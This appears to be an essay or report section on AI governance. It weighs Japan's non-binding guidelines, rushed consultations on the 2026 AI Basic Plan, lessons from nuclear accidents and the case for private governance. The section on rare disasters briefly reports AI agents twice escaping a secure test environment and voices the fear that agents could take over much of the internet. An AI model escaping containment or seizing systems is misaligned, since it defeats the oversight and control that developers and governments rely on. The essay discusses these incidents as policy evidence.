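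Guidance can deter companies even when it is not binding, as the Japanese economy ministry's guide to civil liability for AI may do. The guide warned that an AI service offering legal analysis without a lawyer's judgement might count as practising law without a licence. A start-up may well drop such a product after reading this, and no court will then decide whether the guide was right. In June 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, asked officials to keep reviewing this interpretation so that uncertainty would not hold back Japanese companies.

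The federation also complained about the number of guidelines. When several ministries issue their own, a company has to read them all and work out whether they conflict. The federation asked ministries to refer to one another's guidelines and agree on how to interpret them. The AI Strategic Headquarters exists partly to do this kind of ordinary coordination.

Supporters of soft law can fairly reply that officials publish their guidance and can correct it quickly, and that companies remain free to disagree. That reply depends on officials listening before they publish, and Japan's recent record on this is poor.

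### A five-day consultation

The Japanese government published the draft of its second AI Basic Plan on Friday, 19 June 2026, and asked for comments by the following Tuesday. The Japan Association of New Economy protested that officials could not properly learn the industry's views in less than a week, and asked for a comment period of about a month. It said it had made a similar complaint about the December 2025 guidelines.

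BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, also objected. It said it had too little time to study the draft and consult its members, and asked for at least 30 days. It sent its recommendations on 10 July, more than two weeks after the deadline and four days before the cabinet adopted the plan.

The industry federation submitted 25 comments despite the short deadline, and the working group later heard from six companies before drafting penalties. A group with policy staff in Tokyo can respond over a weekend, but a small hospital or a patients' association probably cannot. A rushed consultation therefore gives more weight to organisations that already have officials' attention, which makes regulatory capture more likely.

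A 30-day consultation would have ended on 19 July, only five days after the cabinet adopted the plan. Even with time to read the responses, it would probably have delayed the plan by only weeks. The government can defend its speed by citing the rapid spread of AI agents, but a government that asks companies for voluntary cooperation loses little by allowing four weeks for comment, as the panels behind the AI Promotion Act did. It may also learn in advance which parts of its guidance companies cannot follow.

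### Rare disasters

Writing about Japan, Wang and Yokoyama warned that a company's reputation suffers only after something goes wrong, which may be too late if the first accident is a catastrophe. The warning also applies to the nuclear and chemical industries, since each created its scheme after a serious accident.

A clean record can also be misleading. According to Wallace, American nuclear plants had operated for 400 reactor-years without a major event before Three Mile Island. (One reactor running for one year is one reactor-year.) Suppose the true rate was one major accident every 133 reactor-years. The chance of getting through 400 of them without an accident would be

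(1 − 1/133)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The record makes a rate that high unlikely but does not rule it out. A fleet of 100 reactors with that accident rate would have a major accident about every 16 months. Frontier developers have a much shorter history, and each new model differs from the last, so we can infer even less from their record.

The best reply is that companies and governments can learn from near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face did little economic damage, but Amodei gave it as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No law required OpenAI to pause training in September 2026, but it did so for a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment, according to a Fortune headline.

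These reactions are encouraging, but the second escape suggests that whatever OpenAI changed after the first was not enough. Near misses help only if someone notices and reports them, and OpenAI took almost two months to discover the Medicare breach. Some disasters may not be preceded by smaller incidents. If a model can help design a biological weapon, the first successful attack could kill many people. For risks like this, governments need to test models and check safeguards in advance, and they cannot rely on companies' fear of bad publicity to get access.

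### The case for private governance

Other critics think governments already ask too much of companies. *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk* (Hemphill and Longstreet, 2023) makes the usual argument that companies, trade associations and standards bodies can write rules faster than governments can. Private standards also apply easily across borders, because nobody has to settle which country's law applies. This is an advantage for AI, since Japan and Britain both struggle to regulate foreign developers.

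The White House accord of September 2026 takes much the same approach. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

This case also rests on the cost of rules. *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) presents the US Chamber of Commerce's view of a set of AI bills in New York City. The Chamber argued that the bills' definitions were so broad that they could cover ordinary office software and customer-service tools. Some bills would also have required companies to meet standards that officials had not yet written. The Chamber wanted clear public standards before enforcement.

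These are good objections to broad or premature rules. They apply much less to a narrow duty for a few frontier developers, and the Chamber itself distinguished frontier systems from routine software. The demand for standards first also supports coordination, since someone has to bring companies and experts together to write them.

Hemphill and Longstreet concede that soft law lacks effective enforcement and may even help companies justify bad behaviour. They cite earlier research that found combining industry rules with government oversight to be the most promising approach. The contrast between INPO and Responsible Care supports the same conclusion.

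The Japan Association of New Economy proposed a different incentive, which is to reduce or remove a company's legal liability if it follows the guidelines and its AI still causes harm. Otherwise, it argued, companies have no reason to follow soft law. The association overlooks the pressures of reputation and government contracts, but it identifies a weakness in soft law, which is that careful companies get little legal benefit from their effort.

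Lower liability could also attract companies that are more likely to cause harm. King and Lenox thought that heavy polluters might join Responsible Care partly because membership could help show, after an accident, that they had not been negligent. Japan's guidelines are vague enough that a careless company could claim to have followed them and leave an injured patient without compensation. Reducing liability would be safer if companies earned the reduction only for specific precautions that an independent tester had checked. For example, a hospital-software firm would have to prove that a doctor reviews every summary, and a written policy requiring the review would not be enough.
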